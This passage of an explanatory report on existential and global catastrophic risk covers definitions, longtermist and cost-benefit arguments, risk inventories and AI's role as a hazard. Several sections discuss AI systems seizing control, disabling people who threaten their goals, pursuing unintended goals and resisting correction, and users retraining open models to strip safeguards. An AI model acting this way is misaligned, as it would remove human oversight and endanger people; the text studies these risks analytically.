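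Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe can also depend on when it is judged. If the dictatorship fell after ten years, an observer looking back could say that no existential catastrophe had occurred, even though someone judging at the time of the takeover, on the evidence available, would have said that one had. Greaves prefers to judge by the prospects rather than the outcome, partly because trivial acts can have enormous, unforeseeable consequences. Helping a stranger across the road might change who is born, and so lead to a tyranny a century later, but it would be strange to call the help a catastrophe.

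Evidence can also mislead. In another of Greaves's cases, AI makes a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still reasonably hopes for a successful revolt. Greaves wants to count the takeover as the catastrophe and the later discovery that it is permanent as only bad news. The test therefore depends on what the event would bring about, not on what people would learn from it. Greaves also requires the loss to be permanent, so the final definition is the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future.

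These refinements clarify the concept of existential catastrophe but do not make such catastrophes easier to observe. Nobody would survive human extinction to record it, and people living under a dictatorship or after a collapse could seldom be sure that it was permanent. Researchers will therefore never have statistics on existential catastrophes comparable to those on aviation accidents.

### Would humanity recover?

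Writing for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Beckstead (2015) argued in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* against the conclusion that anyone concerned with the far future should concentrate on extinction, which would follow if people nearly always recovered from lesser disasters. Open Philanthropy defined global catastrophic risks as those that could change humanity's "very long-term trajectory" for the worse. Its examples ranged from a dramatic slowdown in the rise of living standards to the end of industrial civilisation or human extinction. On this definition, a global catastrophe may turn out to be existential, and the two categories overlap heavily.

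Beckstead argues that, for almost every hazard, an event that kills hundreds of millions of people is much more likely than one that kills everybody. If there is also some chance that civilisation would never fully recover from such an event, multiplying the two probabilities could give a total danger to humanity's future roughly as large as the danger from outright extinction.

Beckstead thought recovery from a global catastrophe significantly more likely than not, but saw little ground for confidence. The scientific and social progress of the last few centuries has no parallel, and historians disagree about its causes. David Christian told Beckstead that some very general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could pass knowledge down the generations. Joel Mokyr traced the Industrial Revolution to an unusual scientific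 culture in Europe, and thought no country would have developed computers or antibiotics without it. If Mokyr is right, a disaster that destroyed that culture might stop progress for a very long time.

A disaster could also cause a lasting loss in more specific ways. Much of the skill of doing original science passes from teacher to student, and a catastrophe could strike hardest in the few places where that skill is concentrated. If progress stalled for a long time, people might use up the fossil fuels that a second industrial revolution would need, or suffer another disaster while they were still weak. The survivors might also live under harsher governments and build dangerous technology with less care. Beckstead admits that a catastrophe could help in some ways, for instance by frightening societies into preparing for worse, but judges that the harm would outweigh the benefits.

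The opposing view is that people are hard to kill off and good at rebuilding. Beckstead quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who pointed out that enough people to preserve the species could survive most disasters in bunkers stocked with food and medicine. Bostrom expected survivors to rebuild eventually, even after a complete collapse. He wrote that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain what would prevent recovery. An endless cycle of collapse and recovery seems unlikely too, because each new civilisation would have another chance to break out of it.

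We can't tell from history whether an industrial civilisation would recover from losing a third of its people, because nobody has seen it happen. Europe recovered from the Black Death, but it had less to lose before modern science and industry. The disasters of the industrial age have killed far smaller shares of humanity. Both sides think recovery is likely, but they disagree about how much weight to give the chance that it fails.

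### When the ranking reverses

This example uses **invented numbers** to show how much depends on that chance. Suppose that this century a pandemic might kill a tenth of humanity, and that a regime or an AI system might seize control of the world. The chance of permanent loss is the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that humanity never recovers from it.

| Invented figures | Chance of the catastrophe | Chance of no recovery if it happens | Chance of permanent loss |
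|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Takeover | 2% | 50% | 1% |

The pandemic is five times as likely as the takeover to cause a global catastrophe, but the takeover is ten times as likely to cause permanent loss. Two people can therefore agree on every figure in the table and still set opposite priorities, depending on which outcome they most want to prevent. Beckstead's doubts about recovery matter so much because if the chance of never recovering from the pandemic were 10% instead of 1%, the two hazards would be equally likely to cause permanent loss.

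Many researchers think AI resembles the takeover more than the pandemic. Muehlhauser thought so because a virus or an asteroid doesn't look for survivors, whereas a superintelligent machine could find and disable the people it recognised as a threat to its goals. Bunkers would give little protection. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, adds two outcomes that could be permanent without killing everyone. People might lose control of the future to AI systems, or a government might use AI to maintain an unusually repressive and long-lived dictatorship. Past tyrannies depended on soldiers and officials who could desert, and on rulers who died. A regime that relied on obedient machines would have fewer of these weaknesses.

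Not every AI catastrophe would be permanent. If a terrorist used a model to design a virus that caused a pandemic, humanity would be as likely to recover as from a similar pandemic with another cause. Beckstead thought that deliberate misuse of advanced AI was arguably more likely than extinction caused by a machine with the wrong goals, but that AI was also the only field where extinction might be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe.

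Some philosophers also question the fear of a permanent takeover by machines. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that this shows AI systems would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money is useful too, but most people don't rob banks, because they care about other things. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused on sound moral grounds. This is evidence that such a model can recognise a monstrous plan, but weaker evidence about how a far more capable system would act when nobody was asking it questions.

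### What each term commits its user to

A global catastrophic risk, in the usual sense, is defined by the scale of the harm it could cause. Calling something a global catastrophic risk requires a threshold for that harm and some reason to think the event could reach it, but no view about the far future. If the event happens, others can check whether it reached the threshold by counting the dead or surveying the damage.

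Calling something an existential risk is a stronger claim than calling it a global catastrophic risk. The speaker has to believe that the loss could be permanent and, for anything short of extinction, also needs a standard for judging that most of the possible value has been lost. Usually the speaker also believes that humanity's future would otherwise have been worth having. Bostrom points out that the definition does not require this belief, since premature extinction counts as an existential catastrophe even on views that regard it as harmless. But people who held such a view would have little reason to prioritize preventing extinction.

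"Extinction" is the narrowest of the three terms and the only purely factual one. The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* refers only to extinction, so its signatories took no position on dystopia or lasting collapse. American law can cause confusion because the 2022 Act uses "existential risk" to mean only human extinction. Ord would count a permanent AI-run dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, but the Act's definition excludes it.

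The distinction may also affect how a risk should be managed. Societies have learned to handle floods, epidemics and air crashes largely by suffering them and then improving their defences. Bostrom argued in 2002 that this method cannot work for existential risks because nobody gets a second attempt. Governments would therefore have to act on foresight and accept the cost of precautions that may prove unnecessary. This is a strong argument if the danger is real. But governments that act on foresight can't discover that a danger was imaginary in the usual way, by waiting to see whether it happens, so the case for costly precautions has to be correspondingly good.

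### The argument from future generations

Many people who prioritize existential risk are longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Their best-known thought experiment comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing everyone would also end any future humanity might have had on a planet that could stay habitable for another billion years.

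Bostrom estimated that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time, and the planet stays habitable for a billion years, there could be at least 10^16 future lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 10^16 × 10^-8, or 100 million lives in expectation. With settlements in space or minds that run on computers, the number of possible future lives grows by dozens of orders of magnitude. Bostrom concluded that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

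Most people do not share Parfit's view unprompted, but more do when asked to think about the long-term future. In a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share was 50% among people prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

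People can worry about extinction for reasons that don't depend on calculations about the number of future lives. Bostrom mentions the philosopher Robert Adams, who regarded the human future as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Others may feel a duty to hand on what they inherited. These are reasons to take extinction seriously, but they don't determine how much a government should spend to make it slightly less likely.

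### The argument from people alive now

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assess catastrophe prevention without counting future generations, using the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They set a high threshold for a global catastrophe, at least 5 billion deaths. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, including better laboratory safety, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens and research on AI safety. They estimate that the package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

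The value of a life in such an analysis comes from what people pay to avoid small dangers. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, preventing one expected death is worth $7 million to them. Shulman and Thornley use that figure, the lowest in the Department of Transportation's range, and reason as follows:

- With 5 billion deaths in a world of fewer than 9 billion people, an American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in the catastrophe. A cut of 0.1 points in its probability reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
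- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.
- About 80% of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The benefit exceeds the cost even if we count neither foreigners nor people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley find benefits more than 20 times the cost when they use a more typical value for a life, a lower discount rate and their best guess of a 0.5-point reduction.

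The weakest figure is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. It rests on a claim that, across many imagined versions of the present world consistent with what people know, the package would avert a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. There are no measurements to check this claim against. On the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at about one world in 1,600, so the margin for error is modest unless the more generous assumptions hold. The case for pandemic measures is much firmer. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, which would justify spending $32 billion a year to cut the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Pandemics that bad happen about once a century, so experience gives some idea of the starting risk, whereas there is no comparable record for AI.

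Longtermists would want to go further. Shulman and Thornley expect that a government that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss would build sealed colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation, and would pay scientists not to develop risky technologies. It would need higher taxes and deep cuts to programmes such as Social Security, and voters would vote it out. The difference in aims is clearest with such refuges, which do poorly in ordinary cost-benefit analysis because they would save only a small share of the people alive when disaster struck, but which could turn a permanent collapse into a temporary one.

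Shulman and Thornley nevertheless advise longtermists to settle for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The most effective measures against existential risk already pass it, and later ones achieve less because earlier ones have removed part of the danger. Longtermists can then try to persuade citizens to pay for extras such as refuges. If each American gave $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually. A longtermist could object that caring about future people doesn't require unlimited sacrifice, any more than caring about distant foreigners does. That is a fair defence of longtermism as a moral view, but it gives governments no rule for when to stop spending.

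### Objections from contractualism and rights

Contractualists hold that an act is right if one could justify it to each person it affects. They compare people's complaints one at a time and do not add many small ones together to outweigh a large one. Emma Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* argues that this approach is largely incompatible with longtermism. Her *Longtermism and aggregation* extends the objection to other moral views based on similar doubts about adding up claims.

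Suppose that a sum of money could either save one child from certain death or give each of a trillion future people a one-in-a-billion better chance of life. The second option saves 1,000 lives in expectation. But a contractualist would save the child, because each future person would gain at most a one-in-a-billion chance, which is almost nothing compared with the child's claim.

The objection does not apply to Shulman and Thornley's proposal. Their package would cost each American about $1,200 and, by their cautious estimates, give each a reduction in risk worth nearly $2,000, so it can be justified to each person without adding up benefits across people. Contractualism can also take account of the future. Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, argues that it can explain why a policy that puts later people's interests at risk wrongs those people. This reply works better for some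 existential catastrophes than for others. People born into a permanent dictatorship or a ruined world would have a complaint against those who caused it. After extinction there would be no later people to complain, so the contractualist case would have to rest on the people who were killed.

Critics who start from justice and rights ask who would lose out. Justice Everywhere's *Bednets versus Rocket Ships* describes a "Far-Future Priority Objection", that longtermism could gradually draw resources away from people in need today, above all in poor countries. It cites estimates that $100 spent on malaria bednets saves 0.025 lives, while the same sum spent on preventing an AI takeover adds a trillion lives. If a person at risk of malaria has a right to be helped, that right holds no matter how many people might exist later.

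One reply is that rights also count against taking the risk. People alive today have a strong claim against companies and governments exposing them to a serious danger of death without their consent, whatever happens to later generations. Longtermists can also accept that some duties to the living come first, and apply their reasoning only to the resources left over.

Thorstad argues, on more empirical grounds, that if the leading arguments for AI takeover risk are weak, the case for spending on poverty and health becomes relatively stronger. But the figure of a trillion lives would have to be 40 trillion times smaller before bednets were the better choice on the numbers alone. Critics who accept this way of counting will therefore gain little by disputing the size of the risk, unless they can show that it is almost zero.

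## Which risks are counted alongside AI?

Nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI appear on nearly every recent list of global catastrophic risks. Lists that cover natural hazards add asteroids and supervolcanoes. Nanotechnology, which Bostrom ranked first in 2002, has almost disappeared from these lists. Researchers disagree about whether to include totalitarian government.

### Three inventories

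Bostrom and Cirkovic arranged their 2008 volume by source of danger. One group of chapters covers natural risks, with supervolcanoes, comets and asteroids, and radiation from exploding stars. Another covers unintended consequences, including climate change, pandemics, AI and accidents in particle physics. The last covers hostile acts, among them nuclear war and terrorism, biological weapons, nanotechnology and a stable totalitarian regime.

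Most of the second list comes from Congress's 2022 Act, which led to RAND's assessment of six hazards. The Act's list refers only to "emerging technologies", so AI's separate place is partly the researchers' choice. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) took the phrase to mean AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms. They gave AI its own chapter and covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

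The third list comes from *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' latest Doomsday Clock statement. Since 1947 the magazine has used the clock to show how close it thinks the world is to disaster, represented by midnight. In January 2026 its board set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The setting is a judgement about the state of the world and doesn't correspond to any probability. The board considers only human-made dangers, so leaving out asteroids doesn't mean it thinks they are harmless.

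| | 2008 volume | RAND, 2024 | Doomsday Clock, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asteroids and comets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervolcanoes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exploding stars | Yes | No | No |
| Particle physics accidents | Yes | No | No |
| Nanotechnology | Yes | No | No |
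| Totalitarianism | Yes | No | As an aggravating factor |
| Mirror life | No | No | Yes |

Concern about nanotechnology probably faded because the tiny self-copying, weapon-building machines that people feared still don't exist. A similar fear has returned in biology over "mirror life", hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. In December 2024 scientists from nine countries warned that such cells might escape the normal controls on growth and spread through every ecosystem, killing people, animals and plants. Concern about particle accelerators faded with better reason, because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them.

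Authors disagree about totalitarianism partly because they define catastrophe differently. Ord counts a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists does not consider the rise of autocracies an existential threat in itself, but thinks it weakens cooperation between countries and so makes the other dangers harder to reverse. RAND's team treated the failure of governments as a possible result of each hazard and did not assess tyranny separately.

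Climate change is on all three lists, but its rank varies. The Global Challenges Foundation placed it first in its 2026 report, ahead of biodiversity collapse, according to a survey of risk reports by the World Academy of Art and Science. RAND's researchers were much less sure that it could cause a global catastrophe. Research on global catastrophic and existential risk has grown from about ten studies published in 2010 to about 150 in 2023. The early work concentrated on natural hazards, but interest moved to climate change around 2010 and to AI in the last decade.

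### Natural and human-caused risks

Risks are usually divided into natural ones, such as asteroids, and human-caused or "anthropogenic" ones, such as nuclear war. Estimating the two kinds requires different evidence. Politics does not affect how often supervolcanoes erupt, so their rate over the past 100,000 years is a fair guide to the next century. But the chance of nuclear war can change within a week, and the decades since 1945 are of little help in estimating it for a future with different leaders and weapons.

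The available remedies differ too. Nobody knows a credible way to stop a supereruption, but governments can dismantle warheads and laboratories can decide not to make mirror cells. Still, dangers that people created are not always easy to control, because control depends on getting many parties to act together, which can be harder than the engineering. People created the rise in carbon dioxide, for example, and its concentration in the air is still reaching new highs after more than thirty years of climate negotiations. The Bulletin's organisers are therefore too quick to believe that people can control these dangers because people created them.

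Some hazards fit neither category neatly. A pandemic can start with an infected animal, a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. Even natural pandemics become more likely as people clear forests, keep more livestock and travel more. Willis and colleagues therefore use three groups. Supervolcanoes and objects from space are rare natural processes. Pandemics, climate change and nuclear war arise from human processes that have existed for decades or centuries but are changing. The third group contains only AI, a novel process that has not yet caused a catastrophe.

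### How RAND made its assessment

The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave the work to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. The Act called for a description of possible catastrophes over the next 30 years, including very unlikely ones, with estimates of their likelihood and consequences where feasible and credible. It also called for an assessment of whether the risks would rise or fall significantly in the next decade. The researchers reviewed published, unclassified studies rather than building new models or polling experts, so the quality of their findings depends on how well others have studied each hazard.

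For every hazard they asked the same questions about its causes, consequences and timing, the possible responses and the quality of the evidence. They considered four kinds of consequence:

- deaths;
- damage to ecosystems;
- disruption of economies and governments;
- loss of "human capability", which includes health and control over one's surroundings.

They didn't judge risks by deaths alone because a disaster that killed relatively few people might still bring society to a halt. They also included harms that build up slowly, such as the steady spread of AI through critical infrastructure, which might eventually lead to collapse.

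The most controversial choice was not to put the six hazards on a single scale of probability. Willis and colleagues argue that the evidence for some hazards is too thin, and that asking experts for numbers wouldn't solve this where the experts have little evidence themselves. They add that the hazards arise from such different processes that ranking them by probability would mislead more than inform. For example, figures for asteroids and AI printed in the same column would look equally reliable. The researchers instead traced how each disaster might unfold, which shows where people could intervene and which steps nobody understands.

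This is a reasonable way to describe AI risk, but it is less helpful for setting a budget. An official who divides money among six hazards implicitly judges their probabilities. RAND instead sorts hazards by the quality of the evidence and by how much of the world they would affect. Governments should make detailed plans where the evidence is adequate, and fund research and choose policies they can adjust later where it is poor. An official can use this approach to decide what kind of work to fund for each hazard, but not how much to spend.

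### The six hazards

The researchers did report probabilities for individual hazards where the literature offered them.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Next decade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption in roughly 15,000 years | No change | Clear record of eruptions, uncertain global effects |
| Asteroids | 30 metres across: every 100 years; 300 metres: every 100,000 years; 3 kilometres: every 10 million years | Steady or falling | Craters and surveys of the sky |
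| Climate change | Warming this century above 2°C: over 90%; above 4°C: under 1% | Rising | Good for temperatures to 2050, weak for knock-on effects |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Rising | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Pandemics | No overall figure | Rising | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and attacks |
| AI | No figure | Rising, by an unknown amount | Few data and little rigorous modelling |

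**Supervolcanoes.** A supereruption produces about 1,000 cubic kilometres of ash and rock, at least 100 times as much as Mount Pinatubo did in 1991. The most recent known one was at Taupō in New Zealand, about 26,500 years ago. Older estimates of the average interval run as high as 714,000 years, but geologists have since learned to correct for deposits that have eroded or not been found, and the latest estimate from rocks is 17,000 years. A separate study of sulphur in polar ice gives 14,300 years, which supports the estimate from rocks, though it rests on only three eruptions. An interval of 14,300 years implies about a 0.7% chance of a supereruption in any given century.

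Hot gas and rock from a supervolcanic eruption would kill nearly everyone within about 100 kilometres. Sulphur in the upper atmosphere would dim the sunlight and cool the planet for up to three years, and the resulting hunger would probably kill far more people. The researchers estimate that hundreds of millions to billions would eventually die, but they have low confidence in this range because few scientists have studied it carefully.

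**Asteroids and comets.** An object 30 metres across could devastate a city, one of 300 metres a country, and one of 3 kilometres the whole world. Astronomers have already found most of the asteroids wider than a kilometre that could hit the Earth, and none of them poses a threat for at least a century. The near-term danger from large asteroids is therefore lower than the long-run average. Comets are harder to detect in time, but comet impacts are less than a hundredth as likely as asteroid impacts. Asteroid impacts are also the natural hazard that people have the best chance of preventing. NASA's DART mission showed in 2022 that a spacecraft could change an asteroid's path by crashing into it.

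**Climate change.** Under current policies and pledges, warming this century will most likely be between 2°C and 3°C. The team considers 2°C catastrophic for some places but not for the world. Most economic studies they reviewed estimate that warming will reduce global output in 2100 by 1–2%, compared with a world without warming, though some recent ones estimate larger losses. They found no published study suggesting that a single climate disaster could kill a quarter of humanity.

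The low probability of 4°C of warming is only partly reassuring, because it depends on countries keeping to current policies and pledges, and because it describes temperature rather than harm. Droughts, failed harvests and migration could make one another worse, and scientists can't yet say how likely such a chain is. Willis and colleagues list these cascades among four ways climate change might still cause a global catastrophe. The others are a surge in emissions, a climate more sensitive than expected, and ice sheets or ecosystems that collapse at lower temperatures.

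A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, mainly through famine. Estimates of its likelihood vary widely because there are almost no past cases to base them on. The mathematician Martin Hellman put the chance at about 1% a year, which compounds to about 54% by 2100.

The researchers are more confident that nuclear war would not cause extinction. Soot from burning cities would block sunlight. If 50 Hiroshima-type bombs hit each city with more than 10 million people, the worst-case estimate is that less than 165 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs put at least 750 million tonnes there. An arsenal designed to kill everyone might be possible, but no country is known to have built one.

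**Pandemics.** Natural outbreaks remain the main danger for the next decade, and pandemics like Covid-19 may become two to four times as frequent. To start a pandemic deliberately, an attacker would have to obtain and process a pathogen, turn it into a weapon, plan the attack and release the pathogen. Failure at any step would probably ruin the attempt, but better and cheaper biotechnology is making some of the steps easier. Medicine is also improving, so outbreaks could become more common without becoming more deadly.

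### What sets AI apart

Unlike an asteroid, an AI system can destroy a city only through people, machines or institutions that act on what it produces. Willis and colleagues therefore describe AI mainly as an amplifier of other dangers. It could give an attacker useful knowledge, or influence an important system in ways the system's owners did not intend. They also treat AI as a hazard in its own right, which might destabilise economies and governments or take decisions away from humans.

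This double role makes risks hard to count. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, the deaths could go under AI, under pandemics or under both. Anyone who added up separate totals for the six hazards would count some disasters twice. A better question for policy is how much lower the total risk would be with safer AI. That reduction would include the risk of many disasters that look like wars or epidemics.

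The researchers found little empirical evidence on the likelihood or consequences of an AI catastrophe, and little rigorous modelling to make up for it. They call the likelihood "deeply uncertain", a technical term for cases where any probability would be imprecise and people may not know all the possible outcomes. Their account of the trend isn't entirely consistent. In the chapter on AI, they write that the risks will grow as AI becomes more capable and more widely used, but in the summary they warn that nobody can determine the extent of the change with any confidence. The two statements are compatible if the risk is rising by an unknown amount. On a stricter reading of the summary, even the direction is uncertain, because better safeguards might outpace the growth in capabilities.

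AI is also the only hazard for which the assessment marks response and recovery as "not applicable", on the grounds that the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. For the other five, it lists measures such as stocks of food and medicine, evacuation and faster vaccine development. Marking them "not applicable" makes sense for a permanent loss of control over AI, but not for every disaster AI could contribute to. If AI helped cause a pandemic or a long blackout, hospitals, food reserves and repair crews would be as useful as they would be without AI's involvement. The researchers expect AI to do much of its harm by amplifying familiar hazards, so preparing for those hazards also helps prepare for AI.

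The chapter describes existing AI systems as narrow, each useful in a single area of thought, which is no longer true of the leading ones. Their wider abilities make several of the feared kinds of misuse more plausible, but are not evidence of how often that misuse would end in catastrophe.

### When the risks combine

*Converging Risks* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, centres on the idea of AI as an amplifier. The federation is a think tank founded in 1945 by scientists from the atomic bomb project. The report drew on workshops with more than 300 participants about AI in biology, cyber security, nuclear policy and the armed forces. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, paid for the work and helped organise it. This may have influenced the choice of subject, though the federation says the views are its own.

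The authors use a formula from national security:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the people who might do harm, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability means the weak points they could exploit, and consequence is the damage that would follow. Threat and vulnerability together correspond roughly to probability in the simpler formula of probability times harm. The longer formula helps show why AI worries the authors, who think it may raise all three factors at once. If AI increased each by half, the risk would more than triple (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4). Nobody has a unit for measuring threat, so the formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation.

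In biology, an AI system that helps a scientist analyse data might also help someone with a dangerous experiment. RAND's researchers point out that information from AI adds to the danger only if attackers can't get it elsewhere and lack of knowledge is their main obstacle. A person who knew how to make a pathogen would still need materials, practical skill and a way to test it.

AI can speed up both attack and defence in cyber security, because both involve searching for flaws in software, whether to exploit or repair them. Which side benefits more may depend on who gets the best tools first. The federation therefore recommends delaying wide access to capabilities that favour attackers while strengthening the use of AI in defence.

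Time is the main concern with nuclear weapons, because leaders might have only tens of minutes between the detection of a missile launch and the first explosion. AI could help them by sorting warning signals faster, but it could also mislead them when they have no time to check its advice. The United States, Russia and China are all bringing AI into their armed forces. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wants the three countries to discuss guidelines for its use, especially in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

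The Federation of American Scientists describes three camps on the future of AI. One thinks AI is overhyped, a second sees it as a powerful but normal technology, like electricity, and a third expects autonomous systems that people may be unable to control. The report focuses mostly on the last two views. Misuse and hasty adoption are dangerous under both, so measures such as better testing, secure models and stronger public health make sense whichever is right. A costly treaty to limit the most powerful systems is much easier to justify if the third camp is right.

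### How good are the comparisons with nuclear war and pandemics?

The case for public action against other global catastrophic risks also applies well to AI. Protection against a worldwide disaster is a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they pay for it. A country that monitors new diseases also protects its neighbours, and an AI company that spends a year on safety tests pays for work that benefits everyone. Left to themselves, companies and countries will tend to do too little of this. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that takes more care may lose customers to its rivals.

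Shelters and missile defences are expensive and might not work, so avoiding a nuclear war is far better than trying to survive one. The same preference for prevention applies to AI disasters that nobody could reverse. But prevention is easier when people know what they are preventing. Officials can count warheads and inspect laboratories, whereas researchers are still arguing about which tests would reveal a dangerous AI system.

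International agreements are a more doubtful model for AI. Despite deep mistrust, governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and a ban on biological weapons, so rivals can cooperate when they fear the same outcome. But that cooperation may not last. The last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons was about to expire when the Doomsday Clock statement came out, and no nuclear-armed state has signed the treaty that would ban nuclear weapons. AI would also be harder to monitor. Inspectors could look for the huge data centres that train the largest models, but anyone with a finished model can copy it onto a few disks.

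The commercial benefits of AI are a bigger difference. Nuclear warheads have no everyday civilian use, so getting rid of them would change little in people's daily lives, whereas halting AI could delay medicines and other useful work. RAND's researchers handle such cases by assessing "net risk", which weighs the danger that remains after precautions against the technology's benefits. They also apply this idea to pandemics, because research on dangerous viruses can cause accidents but can also help produce vaccines. AI is therefore easier to compare with biology than with nuclear weapons.

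Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and making one requires rare materials and large factories, whereas companies, universities and private individuals all over the world have AI. Biotechnology is also spreading more widely as equipment becomes cheaper and easier to use. Controls that depend on a small number of owners may work for the few companies that build the most advanced AI, but they will work less well once others can match those systems.

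The historical record for AI also differs from that for nuclear war, though less than people sometimes suggest. There has been no AI catastrophe to study, but there has also been no large-scale nuclear war between two nuclear-armed countries, so estimates of its probability are poor. Because of hundreds of weapons tests, nuclear experts know far more about the damage such a war would do than about its probability. AI researchers are unsure of both the probability of an AI catastrophe and the damage it would do.

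In some ways climate change, which the 2023 statement does not mention, is a better comparison than pandemics or nuclear war. Like the risk from AI, it is a side effect of profitable activity, with millions of contributors and harms that can build up gradually. It also shows how slowly governments may act when a danger comes with large benefits, even after scientists have measured it well. The comparison is weakest on speed, because emissions have taken more than a century to warm the planet by about 1.5°C, whereas the abilities of AI systems can change greatly between one assessment and the next.

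## How could AI cause a global catastrophe?

Researchers have described four main routes from advanced AI to a global catastrophe. People might use AI to do harm on purpose. Developers or armed forces might cause a disaster by accident, especially if competition makes them hurry. AI systems might pursue goals that nobody intended and resist correction. Or people might gradually lose control of their own societies as AI takes over the work that gave them influence. Researchers have some evidence about the early steps of each route but very little about the last ones.

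In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) gave an early classification of the risks by cause. Their four categories were malicious use (harm from bad intentions), an AI race (harm from competition), organisational risks (harm from accidents) and "rogue AIs" (harm from the systems themselves). They treated the slow loss of control mainly as a result of the race, in which companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI systems. They were listing what could go wrong, so including a danger doesn't mean that they thought it likely.

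*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research in February for a project that governments began at a summit in 2023. In July, a panel of 40 scientists created by the UN General Assembly in 2025 published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio chaired the first project and co-chairs the panel, so agreement between their reports is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The lack of a guarantee is little evidence of how likely such harm is, since scientists couldn't give one for biotechnology either.

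### Deliberate misuse

For misuse to end in catastrophe, someone has to want mass harm and get hold of a capable model. The model has to give them help they couldn't find elsewhere. They have to turn that help into a working attack, and the damage has to spread faster than others can contain it.

Some people want to cause mass harm. In 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to bring about the end of the world, released poison gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills and equipment to create new pathogens. They argue that AI assistants could multiply that number, and the risk, many times over. The risk would not rise in proportion, because someone who relied on an assistant would usually have less practical skill than a trained virologist, but a single success could be enough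 to cause a catastrophe.

Access is hardest to control for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters that make them work. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer can't recall it or suspend a user who asks it for help with a weapon, as a company can with an online model. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

An attempt to use AI to carry out a biological or chemical attack is most likely to fail between getting advice and producing a working weapon. Aum had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and still killed far fewer people than it hoped to. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This precaution doesn't establish that a novice could succeed. The United Nations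 panel finds that AI is steadily lowering the expertise such weapons require, but it can't yet say with confidence how large the risk is.

The gap between getting advice and carrying out an attack is much narrower in cyber security, because the attack itself is code. CyberGym tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws in real software, and the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year, according to the United Nations panel. One model discovered a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders benefit from the same ability. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The step from breaking into computers to causing a global catastrophe is doubtful, because attackers would have to keep power, water or payments out of action in many countries for long enough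 to cause mass deaths, while engineers worked to restore them.

Governments can also misuse AI for surveillance and censorship to keep themselves in power. They already have police and money, and they would not need a new weapon. It is much less certain that one regime could extend its rule to the whole world or make it permanent.

### Accidents and races

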